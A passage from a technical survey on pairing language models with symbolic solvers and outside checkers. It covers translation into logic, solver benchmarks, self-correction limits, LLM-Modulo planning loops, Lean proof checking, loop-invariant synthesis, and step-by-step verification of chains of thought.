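| 2 | 37 | 45 | 95.0 | 89.9 |
| 3 | 25 | 30 | 92.0 | 89.1 |
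| 4 | 30 | 35 | 79.1 | 93.8 |
| 6 | 29 | 27 | 63.4 | 91.6 |
| 8 | 22 | 24 | 52.1 | 90.4 |
| 10 | 31 | 25 | 45.7 | 88.3 |

The last column barely changes with length, since ten additions are no harder for a solver than one. About a tenth of the system's answers are marked wrong, mostly because of errors in the benchmark's answer key. The researchers checked 1,000 answers by hand and found 108 that disagreed with the key. The key was wrong in 107 of these cases. In one story, for example, J is to the right of Y, but the key has Y to the right of J. In the remaining case, the system mistranslated "between 2 and 3" on a clock face. SynSup's lead on the shortest stories is misleading because it learned to reproduce the key's mistakes in training.

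GPT-3 could not learn the clock-face directions from examples, so the prompt lists them all. When it translated a whole story at once, it always missed some facts or got them wrong, so the system translates one sentence at a time.

Translation was harder on CLUTRR, where people wrote the sentences. The system scored between 67% and 83% on the original benchmark, much less than the researchers expected, and they traced this mainly to errors in the data. They then generated 400 new questions with a corrected version of the benchmark's software, and the system answered 363 correctly. Sixteen of the other 37 had faulty data, such as a story in which Maryann tells "her son Bruno" to bathe the dog but Bruno is labeled as her uncle. GPT-3 mistranslated the other 21. For example, it concluded from "Watt and Celestine asked their mother" that Celestine is Watt's mother. Mistranslations caused wrong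 answers on about 5% of these questions, compared with 0.1% on StepGame.

The system also scored 100% on all eight gSCAN test sets, including the walks to the southwest and the adverb "cautiously", which the 2021 model had failed on. The solver constructs each route itself, so it doesn't need a network to propose one. gSCAN is meant to test whether a network can generalize from one example of "cautiously", but here a person wrote a rule that the agent must look left and right before every step, so the score doesn't measure that ability. On 40 block-stacking tasks for a simulated robot, GPT-3 alone found no correct plans, but the solver found one for every task using GPT-3's translations.

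Yang and colleagues wrote all their rules by hand and saw this as the main limitation. Later in 2023, the same three researchers (Ishay, Yang and Lee) had language models write the programs too, in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs*.

### Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM

Many logic puzzles state their own rules, so a model can translate the rules along with the facts and nobody has to write a module. Three other systems from 2023 work this way: Logic-LM (Pan and colleagues), LINC (Olausson and colleagues) and SatLM (Ye and colleagues).

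| System | Target language | Solver | Response to a bad translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM | one of four, depending on the kind of problem | Pyke, Prover9, a constraint solver or Z3 | the model sees the error message and rewrites the formulas |
| LINC | first-order logic | Prover9 | a majority vote over ten translations |
| SatLM | logical and arithmetic conditions | Z3 | no repair, but the system can decline to answer |

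Logic-LM achieved average gains of 39.2% over direct answers and 18.4% over chain of thought on five datasets. Its repair loop relies on error messages, so it mostly fixes formulas that the solver cannot parse. The loop receives no error message when a formula parses but has the wrong meaning.

LINC showed that a solver could compensate for a language model's much smaller size. On ProofWriter, a benchmark of computer-generated rules and facts, the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder+ with LINC beat GPT-4 with chain of thought by 10 percentage points and GPT-3.5 by 38. SatLM scored 23% higher on a difficult set of arithmetic problems than a method in which the model writes an ordinary step-by-step program. The model has to plan the order of the calculation to write such a program, whereas with SatLM it only lists the conditions, and Z3 finds the numbers that meet them.

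Olausson and colleagues also compared the errors made with LINC and with chain of thought. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written partly by experts, GPT-4 did about equally well with both methods but made different errors. LINC's formulas often left out information that the text only implies. Suppose a problem states that all dogs bark and that Rex is a poodle. Unless the model also writes down that poodles are dogs, the prover can neither prove nor disprove that Rex barks, and LINC answers "uncertain". A chain of thought fills such gaps easily, but it is more likely to draw an invalid inference, miss a long proof or end with a conclusion that its own steps don't support.

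### When a solver helps and when it hurts

If the two approaches fail for different reasons, the better choice should depend on the problem. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested this with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. GPT-4o either reasoned in English or wrote a program, using Prolog (a logic programming language) or Python with a library for solving equations or constraints. If the program had a syntax error, the model saw the error message and could try again, up to ten times. Some prompts included one worked example that translates a problem line by line. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

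| Task | Chain of thought | Prolog, no example | Python, no example | Prolog, one example | Python, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | 94.6 | 85.8 | 87.7 | – | – |
| Arithmetic in reverse | 90.3 | 76.2 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| Arithmetic with large numbers | 69.1 | 71.3 | 75.7 | 78.0 | 72.6 |
| Easy Zebra puzzles | 77.9 | 64.6 | 69.7 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| Hard Zebra puzzles | 8.9 | 15.0 | 26.5 | 44.0 | 62.1 |
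| EntailmentBank | 81.8 | 27.4 | – | – | – |

A Zebra puzzle describes a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, favorite food, hair color and so on, and the clues determine who lives where. With H houses and F features there are $(H!)^F$ arrangements, which is 216 for three houses and three features but about $10^{17}$ for six of each. The puzzles suit a solver well because the rules are explicit and the search is large. The solver tries a value, follows the consequences and backtracks when they conflict with a clue.

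GPT-4o tended to make a series of deductions instead, and a single bad one could ruin the solution. One puzzle with three houses has these four clues:

1. Eric lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater.
2. The science fiction reader lives in the third house.
3. The mystery reader lives somewhere to the right of Eric.
4. There is one house between Peter and the pizza lover.

GPT-4o wrongly decided that Peter could not live in the third house because the science fiction reader lives there. Peter is the science fiction reader. Clues 2 and 3 put the mystery reader in the second house and Eric in the first, which leaves only the third house for Peter. A solver never makes this mistake, because "Peter" and "science fiction" are two variables and no constraint requires them to have different values.

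Even with the solver, GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the puzzles grew. The solver's deductions are exact, but GPT-4o still had to write a program that encoded each puzzle correctly and finished running. With Python and one example, it solved 75% of the puzzles with four houses and four features, compared with 12.5% by chain of thought. With six houses and six features, it solved only 12.5% using Python. The Prolog programs solved none of the puzzles in eight of the 25 sizes, all of them large, because they ran out of stack space.

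A solver adds little on grade-school arithmetic, where the deductions are short and the main difficulty is understanding the words. It also helps only if the model leaves the reasoning to it. In one problem, Carmen has X dollars, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, Daisy has $50 more than Samantha, and together they have $400. The right equation is X + (X + 25) + (X + 75) = 400, so X is 100. Without an example to follow, GPT-4o wrote a Prolog program that computes (400 − 75)/3, or about 108. It had done the algebra itself before writing the program, and had left Samantha's extra $25 out of Daisy's share. After seeing one worked example, it wrote an equation for each sentence and left the algebra to the solver, which returned 100.

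The table's third row is an exception. Its problems contain numbers of up to seven digits, so the program helps mainly by doing the arithmetic.

EntailmentBank consists of science questions with a list of relevant and irrelevant facts, and it depends most on unstated rules. One question asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years. Its 25 facts include that light-years measure distance and that stars are light-years apart, and GPT-4o correctly answered "the distance between stats" using chain of thought. When GPT-4o wrote a Prolog program instead, it translated all 25 facts, including "both means two", but none of them gives a rule for what makes a unit the best one for a measurement. GPT-4o made up a rule that selects anything that measures how far an object moves. That rule leads to "distance moved" and "distance travelled", and the program never uses the fact about stars.

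He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem needs little implicit reasoning but a lot of search. The Zebra results strongly support the claim about search. The 54-point drop on EntailmentBank is weaker evidence for the claim about implicit reasoning, because GPT-4o had no worked example there. On hard Zebra puzzles, an example alone raised the Prolog score from 15.0% to 44.0%, so a better prompt might have made the EntailmentBank drop smaller.

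The model's own ability also matters. CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, solved 22.1% of the grade-school problems by chain of thought and 38.9% by writing Python. With the solver, it solved 20.0% of the hard Zebra puzzles, more than twice as many as GPT-4o did by reasoning in English.

### The choice of formal language

If translation is the weak point, a language that models write well should help. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, compared four options on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, another benchmark of computer-generated logic problems. They tested seven language models with eight styles of prompt and allowed no repairs. A translation counts as executable if the solver can read it, and overall accuracy is the product of two rates:

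$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{executable}}{\text{all problems}}\times\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{executable}}$$

| Formal language | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First-order logic, standard notation | 65.3% |
| First-order logic, notation of the NLTK library | 60.4% |
| Answer set programming | 53.9% |
| Pyke, a language of if-then rules | 45.8% |

The first two use the same logic and prover, and the gap between them is within the margin of error. Models had trouble with the two kinds of negation in answer set programming. In that language, "not" means that the rules give no support for a statement, while a minus sign means that the statement is definitely false. Models mixed them up and wrote "-not p1(wren)", which the solver can't parse. With Pyke, they left out line breaks.

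The ranking of the languages changes from model to model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 55% with the NLTK notation and 7% with answer set programs, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did best with answer set programs, at 89%. Beiser and colleagues suspect that the amount of each language in the training data explains this, and they plan to train small models on purpose-built languages. First-order logic can also express more than the other two languages, which the researchers left out of their tests on FOLIO because its problems are practically impossible to state in them.

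### Softened constraints and missing premises

A readable program can still fail to give a unique answer. Its formulas may contradict each other, which leaves no possible answer, or they may be too weak, which leaves several, as with Rex the poodle. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) handles both cases, using Z3 as the solver.

To handle contradictions, their system turns the facts into soft constraints, much as BeliefBank did with a model's answers. Each translated fact φ gets the weight $w(\varphi)=e^{-H(\varphi)}$, where H is the language model's average uncertainty over the formula's tokens. The system then keeps the contradiction-free set of facts with the highest total weight.

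When several answers remain, the system looks for one missing premise that would decide between them. In the Rex example, both "Rex barks" and its negation are consistent with the formulas. Adding "Rex barks" as a premise would assume the answer, so the system searches backwards for a premise that implies it and finds "Rex is a dog". It then prompts the language model to check whether this premise follows from the text or from common sense, and a yes settles the answer. The model only has to confirm one specific fact instead of solving the problem. This targets the weakness that LINC's errors revealed.

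The search covers only a single missing premise. Both remedies also weaken the guarantee that a solver normally provides, because the fact the system drops may be the true one, and the premise it adds is only as reliable as the model that confirmed it.

In tests with Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, the uncertainty weights made little difference. Giving every fact the same weight lowered accuracy on ProofWriter from 86.0% to 84.5% and hardly changed it on the other datasets. A simple filter had a larger effect, and removing it lowered accuracy on FOLIO from 64.5% to 48.0%. The filter replaces a single unreadable formula with a harmless placeholder, but if more than one is unreadable, it sends the whole problem to ordinary chain of thought. More than half of the FOLIO problems went to chain of thought, and the model did worse on them than it normally does with that method. Problems that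 are hard to translate into logic therefore also tend to be hard to reason about in English, which limits how much each method can make up for the other's failures.

### Solvers and reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, can try a possibility, detect a conflict and go back. The solver did much of this on the Zebra puzzles for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Beiser and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained to imitate it, which come last in this table. The table gives each model's best score on ProofWriter or PrOntoQA, in percent.

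| Model | Best score without a solver | Best score with a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 68.8 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 100 |
| Ministral, 8B | 86.6 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.8 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| R1 imitation, 32B | 99.2 | 96.0 |
| R1 imitation, 8B | 87.4 | 69.8 |

The solver helps the small conventional models a great deal, adds almost nothing to DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and makes the two imitations worse. The comparison favors the solver, because its column shows the best of 64 combinations of language, prompt and dataset, while the other column shows the best of only four. These benchmarks are now too easy to show a solver's advantage for a strong model, though a solver might help on harder ones.

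Wang and colleagues report larger benefits for strong models. They sampled 200 problems from each benchmark, including LogicalDeduction, a set of puzzles about ordering objects. The table compares chain of thought, Logic-LM and their own system.

| Model | Benchmark | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Softened constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | PrOntoQA | 96.0 | 92.0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ProofWriter | 72.5 | 89.0 | 98.9 |
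| DeepSeek-R1 | FOLIO | 68.0 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LogicalDeduction | 84.0 | 88.7 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | PrOntoQA | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | ProofWriter | 87.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | FOLIO | 74.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | LogicalDeduction | 76.6 | 88.7 | 90.0 |

However, the experiment limited every output to 1,000 tokens, which is very little for a reasoning model. When Beiser and colleagues cut DeepSeek-R1's limit from 20,480 tokens to 2,048, its best chain-of-thought score fell from 99.0% to 81.8%. Much of the solver's advantage in the table may therefore come from chains of thought that were cut off. The results do suggest that a solver is useful when outputs have to be short, but it was slower here. Across all the models and benchmarks, chain of thought took 266 minutes, Logic-LM took 362 and the softened version took 435.

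On FOLIO, the benchmark with the most natural sentences, both models gained less than four points over chain of thought, although both had plenty of room to improve. With 200 problems, a score near 75% has a standard error of about three points, so GPT-5.4's improvement from 74.5% to 78.1% could be partly luck. Wang and colleagues also checked whether each step of their system's reasoning was justified by the problem, common sense or earlier steps. With GPT-5.4, at most 71% of its ProofWriter chains and 42% of its FOLIO chains passed, far below the share of final answers that were correct.

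## From 2023: outside checkers for plans and proofs

Natural English is hard to translate into logic, but some tasks have answers that are formal from the start. A plan for a robot is a list of commands, and a mathematical proof can be a computer file. For these tasks, the language model can propose answers, as it did in 2021, and a program can test each one directly. Somebody has to supply that program, so many researchers first tried the easier approach of asking the model to check its own work.

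### Why checking looked easy

For many problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. Graph coloring means giving each point of a network one of a few colors so that no two connected points share a color. Finding a coloring can take a very long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. A model that is bad at coloring might therefore still be good at checking.

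Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to language models. The reasoning is about two different algorithms, one that searches and one that scans a list, but a language model produces both answers and verdicts by what they call approximate retrieval from its training data. They see no reason to expect good verdicts unless that data included many corrections.

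Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) question self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by asking why a model that can recognize its mistake didn't give the right answer the first time. A request to review the answer adds no information about the problem, but it changes the prompt, which can lead the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Self-correction with and without the answer key

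Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but some used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on grade-school arithmetic and on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds, stopping when the key confirms the answer | Two rounds without the key |
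|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Much of the gain in the middle column comes from the answer key. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that guessed at random among the options not yet ruled out would correct half of the wrong answers in two tries, raising GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%.

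Every score fell without the answer key, although GPT-4's two-point drop on common sense is within the margin of error for 200 questions. GPT-3.5 changed right arithmetic answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, But Can Correct Them* that models struggled to find mistakes but could usually correct them once shown where they were.

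Having several copies of a model criticize one another did not solve the problem either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, using nine responses per question, scored 83.0% on arithmetic, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose tasks where a program can grade both the answers and the verdicts. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate query, and tried again with its own criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. There were 100 problems of each kind:

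- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph coloring:** color small networks with the fewest possible colors.
- **Blocks world:** plan how a robot hand can restack blocks into a given arrangement.
- **Mystery blocks world:** solve the same planning problems with misleading names for the actions and objects.

They also measured the quality of the verdicts separately. All figures are percentages.

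| Task | Right answers that GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted | Accuracy of first answers | Accuracy after self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7 | 10.4 | 5 | 3 |
| Graph coloring | 95.8 | 6.5 | 16 | 2 |
| Blocks world | 15.5 | 18.6 | 40 | 55 |
| Mystery blocks world | 97.1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |

When checking graph colorings, GPT-4 rejected about 96% of the right ones and 94% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. It was correct 72% of the time, but a program that rejected everything would have been correct 76% of the time, because most of the colorings in the test were wrong.

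The blocks-world verdicts were much better, and the loop helped there. Suppose a generator is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability f. An accepted answer is then right with probability

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,f}$$

which is higher than p whenever a is higher than f. A weak checker should therefore still help. For blocks world the formula gives 75%, and for the Game of 24 it gives 29%, yet the actual loops reached only 55% and 3%.

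The formula assumes that all problems are equally hard and that later guesses are as good as the first. But GPT-4 often criticized connections that didn't exist in the network or misjudged whether an action was possible, and such comments can make the next guess worse. A model may also be worse at finding its own mistakes than another model's. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B detected flaws in another model's reasoning 44.1% of the time, but in its own only 17.3%.

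### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues' alternative, LLM-Modulo, leaves the guessing to the language model and gives the verdict to outside programs:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A converter, often a language model too, puts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. A bank of critics tests it. Hard critics test correctness, while soft critics judge matters such as style and may themselves be language models.
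4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system returns it. If not, a controller combines their objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until it runs out of rounds.

For blocks world the hard critic is VAL, a program that simulates a plan step by step. Before each action, VAL checks that the action's conditions are met. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing lies on the block. VAL then updates its record of the blocks, and after the last action it compares the record with the goal. The Python checker of 2021 worked in much the same way, but its rules covered only part of what can go wrong in a story, while VAL's rules describe blocks world completely.

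A checker is sound if it never passes anything that breaks its rules. If the critics are sound, the loop may not find a plan, but any plan it returns will follow the critics' rules. VAL's feedback raised the success rate in blocks world to 82% within 15 rounds. In mystery blocks world, the rate reached only about 10%, because the model seldom proposed anything close to a valid plan.

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, applied the loop to travel and scheduling. One request was for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. The critics reported that the proposed room required a longer stay and that one breakfast was missing or not in the data, so the model had to revise the plan. The table gives the percentage of requests solved within ten rounds.

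| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meetings with friends | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

All the scores rose, but three quarters of the itinerary requests still ended without an acceptable plan.

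### More guesses or better messages

The loop gives the model extra attempts and feedback on its errors. Stechly and colleagues separated the two effects by using a sound checker throughout and varying what GPT-4 was given after a rejection. In the two columns with identical prompts, GPT-4 received neither its earlier attempts nor any criticism, so the procedure is plain rejection sampling, as in 2021.

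| Task | 15 identical prompts | 25 identical prompts | Told only that the answer is wrong | Told the first error | Told all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 28 | 42 | 36 | 38 | – |
| Graph coloring | 40 | 44 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Blocks world | 68 | 72 | 60 | 87 | 83 |
| Mystery blocks world | 9 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

In three of the four tasks, drawing new answers from the same prompt accounts for most or all of the gain. On those tasks, 25 such draws beat every kind of feedback. Redrawing also uses fewer tokens per attempt, because the prompt doesn't grow with every failure. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes largely from having enough guesses and a sound checker.

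Their own blocks-world results are an exception. Naming the first error beat 15 plain draws by 19 points, while ten more draws added only four. This is probably because only some error messages suggest a repair. If the checker reports that 1+1+4+6 is 12 and not 24, that doesn't show which expression would work. But if it reports that the second action fails because another block is in the way, the model can move that block first.

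Gundawar and colleagues found a similar pattern in calendar scheduling with GPT-4o-mini. A full list of objections worked better than a bare rejection, and the first objection alone worked about as well as the full list. Asking for several candidates in each round raised the score further, from 61.6% to 87.4%. On travel itineraries, deleting rejected hotels from the data in the prompt, so that the model could not choose them again, raised GPT-4o's score from 21.1% to 36.1%.

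### What reasoning models changed

Most of these experiments used models that answered quickly, but *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On 600 blocks-world problems with three to five blocks, o1-preview solved 97.8%, compared with 62.6% for the best conventional model. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. Feedback from a sound checker raised this to 98.2% within seven rounds and increased the cost from $52 to $139.

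They also gave o1-preview 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognized 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A sound checker rejects all 54 plans, but rejecting plans can't show that no valid plan exists, so the loop runs until its budget is gone.

Current models plan far better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with classical planners, which are search programs built for planning, on 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234, while GPT-3.5 had solved none. Gemini still solved 231 when all names were replaced by random strings. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 blocks-world problems in a set chosen to be hard for classical planners, and the better of two such planners solved 22 within its five-minute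 limit.

The claim in the title of Kambhampati and colleagues' paper, that language models can't plan, is therefore out of date, but the case for an outside checker doesn't depend on it. A language model still gives no guarantee that a plan of several hundred steps is valid, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed.

The claim that models can't check plans has also weakened. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave a model the conditions and effects of every action and told it to check its plan one action at a time, working out the state after each. With no outside checker, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a conventional model from 2024, improved from 49.8% to 89.3% on blocks-world problems with three to five blocks. A majority vote over five such critiques gave results close to those with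 a real validator.

Here the model writes out the single pass over the list that the optimists had in mind. It works when the rules are short enough to fit in a prompt and the model follows them reliably. Gemma 2, a smaller model, gained nothing in blocks world. On a harder delivery task, Gemini's score rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%.

Outside planning, the evidence is mixed. According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), self-correction now fixes more answers than it breaks, but in later rounds models get worse at recognizing the correct answers that remain. Part of this decline may be a selection effect, because a correct answer reaches a later round only if the model has already rejected it or has just produced it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much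 more accurately after being trained to do so. This fits Kambhampati and colleagues' remark about corrections in the training data.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has the strictest outside checkers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. A small core program called the kernel then checks every step, regardless of who wrote the proof or how plausible it looks.

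A grader still has to check for unfinished steps, which Lean lets authors mark with the word "sorry", and for theorems that the model has replaced with easier ones. In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) rejected any file containing "sorry" and compared the theorem's text with the original.

The benchmark consists of algebra problems at three levels. The table gives the share of problems that a model proved in Lean in at least one of 64 attempts.

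| Model | Textbook exercises | Honors or graduate level | PhD qualifying exam level or beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 62.7% | 3% | 0% |
| o3 | 51.3% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the models first worked out a proof in ordinary language and then tried to write it in Lean. Mathematicians graded four models' ordinary-language proofs on the two harder levels and found them much more accurate than the Lean versions, even though the models got 64 attempts in Lean and only one in ordinary language. The most common problems in the Lean files were references to theorems that don't exist in Lean's library and a poor command of Lean.

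So Lean rejected many files whose underlying argument was right. A sound checker can have low coverage, meaning that it passes only a small share of the correct answers. In this case, the cause was the models' inability to write in Lean what they had already worked out, rather than the rules of logic. But accepting proofs in ordinary language means relying on experts to read them, which is slow and error-prone for advanced mathematics.

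The models in that test date from 2025, and AI systems have since produced formal proofs of research results. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anyone who doubts the result can focus on whether the formal theorem states it correctly, because Lean's kernel checks the proof itself.

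### A gate that wrong invariants cannot pass

Program verification combines a strict final test with the kind of detailed feedback that helped in blocks world. To prove something about a loop, a verifier usually needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models guess invariants for C programs.

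In their example, a starts at 0 and the counter j at 1. Each pass adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it, then increases j by 1, and the loop stops once j exceeds the positive whole number m. The goal is to prove that a ends up between −m and m. GPT-4o proposed that a always lies between −(j−1) and j−1, that j is at least 1, and that m is positive. These conditions are all true, but they don't prove the goal because they don't rule out j being far larger than m at the end.

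When the researchers replied only that the invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced the first invariant with the goal. The goal fails as an invariant because if a already equals m, one more pass could increase it to m+1.

Their system, LORIS, gives a more precise answer in four steps:

1. It asks the model to explain in ordinary language why its invariants prove the goal.
2. A language model translates the key steps of the explanation into logical implications.
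3. A solver tests each implication. Here it rejects "if j > m, then j = m+1", since j could also be m+2.
4. The system reports this step to the model, which then adds the missing invariant, that j is at most m+1.

Using GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs. An error in the step 2 translation can only produce misleading advice and at worst waste a round, because the final verdict comes from Frama-C, a verification tool that works on the C program itself. Frama-C checks whether the invariants hold at the start, remain true after each pass and imply the goal. In the 2021 story writer, by contrast, a mistranslation by GPT-3 could let a contradiction into the story.

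### Where the rules are complete

In blocks world, Lean and Frama-C, the rules define what a correct answer is. Once someone has stated the goal, the theorem or the property to prove, a plan or proof that passes the check is correct.

Scheduling does not belong in this group, although it appears to. In the meeting task of Gundawar and colleagues, the aim is to see as many friends as possible in a day, but the critic tests only whether each meeting is feasible, so a plan to see just one friend would pass. The calendar benchmark's test was too strict. It accepted only one solution per problem, although some problems have several, so the researchers had to rewrite it before they could use it as a critic.

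The checks for travel planning are further from complete. Critics can test the budget, the flights and the minimum stay, and some test common-sense rules such as variety in the attractions, but nobody can list everything that can go wrong with a holiday. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that most practical planning has this limit. In their account of NASA missions, each critic, human or automated, can at best certify that it found no problem in the aspects of the plan it checks.

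## From 2023: checking each step of a chain of thought

A robot's plan is already a list of commands, but a chain of thought is ordinary prose. In 2023, researchers began checking that prose one step at a time. The checker needs a formula for each step and a way to supply facts the text leaves unstated.

### Right answers from wrong steps

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a boy named Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A model must decide whether Charlie qualifies in 2023 for benefits that go to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. If the model writes "Charlie is at most 15", it has made a mistake, since he is 17 or 18. It will still conclude correctly that he qualifies, so comparing its answer with an answer key can't reveal the mistake.

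A model can also get right answers by guessing. If it reasons correctly through 60% of a set of true-or-false questions and guesses on the rest, it gets about 80% right, and a quarter of those right answers are lucky guesses. This is a problem for a lawyer or doctor who has to defend the reasoning. It is also a problem for training, because a common method trains a model on its own chains of thought that ended in the right answer, including the lucky guesses.

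### Choosing from a list of valid inferences

LogicGuide, which Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, introduced, prevents invalid steps instead of detecting them afterwards. It works in four steps:

1. The model restates the problem's assumptions and its goal in a formal notation.
2. When it is ready to draw a conclusion, it writes a marker that opens an inference.
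3. Peano, a theorem-proving program, lists everything that follows in one step from the assumptions and earlier inferences.
4. Constrained decoding forces the model to pick an item from this list. The model then states it in English and continues.

The model can still misstate an assumption, or make a series of valid inferences that never reaches the goal. Guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, mostly because they had left out a negation. More often, a misstatement, such as writing "sees" in one formula and "see" in another, left the model with nothing to infer. When no valid inferences remained, guided models abstained 78% of the time, whereas without LogicGuide they nearly always guessed. No example in the prompt had shown them how to abstain.

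With the tool, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost perfect on PrOntoQA and rose from chance to about 80% on ProofWriter. LLaMA 13B, a weaker model that used the tool's notation less consistently, did worse on ProofWriter with the tool than without it. On 60 new problems about which calendar actions are permitted, required or forbidden, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 80.0%.

LogicGuide also made models less likely to judge an argument by how plausible its conclusion sounded. Unguided models tended to accept the argument that some librarians are healthy because "some librarians are happy people" and "some happy people are healthy people". The conclusion sounds right but doesn't follow. With the tool, the two GPT models judged such arguments almost perfectly, but they did not always accept the inferences they made with it. In one problem with invented rules, GPT-3.5 Turbo validly inferred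 that Sam, a snake, is a sheep, then stopped because it treated this as a contradiction.

Poesia and colleagues also trained LLaMA 13B on its own PrOntoQA solutions. Training on every unguided chain with a right answer did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Training on guided chains with right answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, and training only on fully certified ones raised it to as much as 86%. After training on 120 guided solutions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 65% on a set of real exam questions without using the tool, up from 52.5% before training. Training on unguided solutions raised its score to 58.3%.

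### How VeriCoT checks a step

LogicGuide works best when a problem states all its assumptions. VeriCoT, the system that Feng and colleagues published in November 2025, checks finished chains about medicine and law, where much goes unsaid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does the translation and Z3 does the logic. The system keeps a record of accepted formulas and handles each step as follows:

1. **Translate.** The model writes the step as a formula, adding new terms to the vocabulary if necessary. If it still fails after several attempts, the step is untranslatable.
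2. **Test for contradiction.** If the record entails the negation of the formula, the step is a contradiction.
3. **Test for entailment.** If the record entails the formula, the step passes.
4. **Look for a premise.** Otherwise, the model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. The system translates them and discards any that conflict with the record. If the rest, together with the record, entail the formula, the step passes. If not, it is ungrounded.

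A chain passes only if all its steps do. This is how VeriCoT handles a correct chain about Charlie:

| Step | Premise that the system adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | the same statement | question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | common sense |
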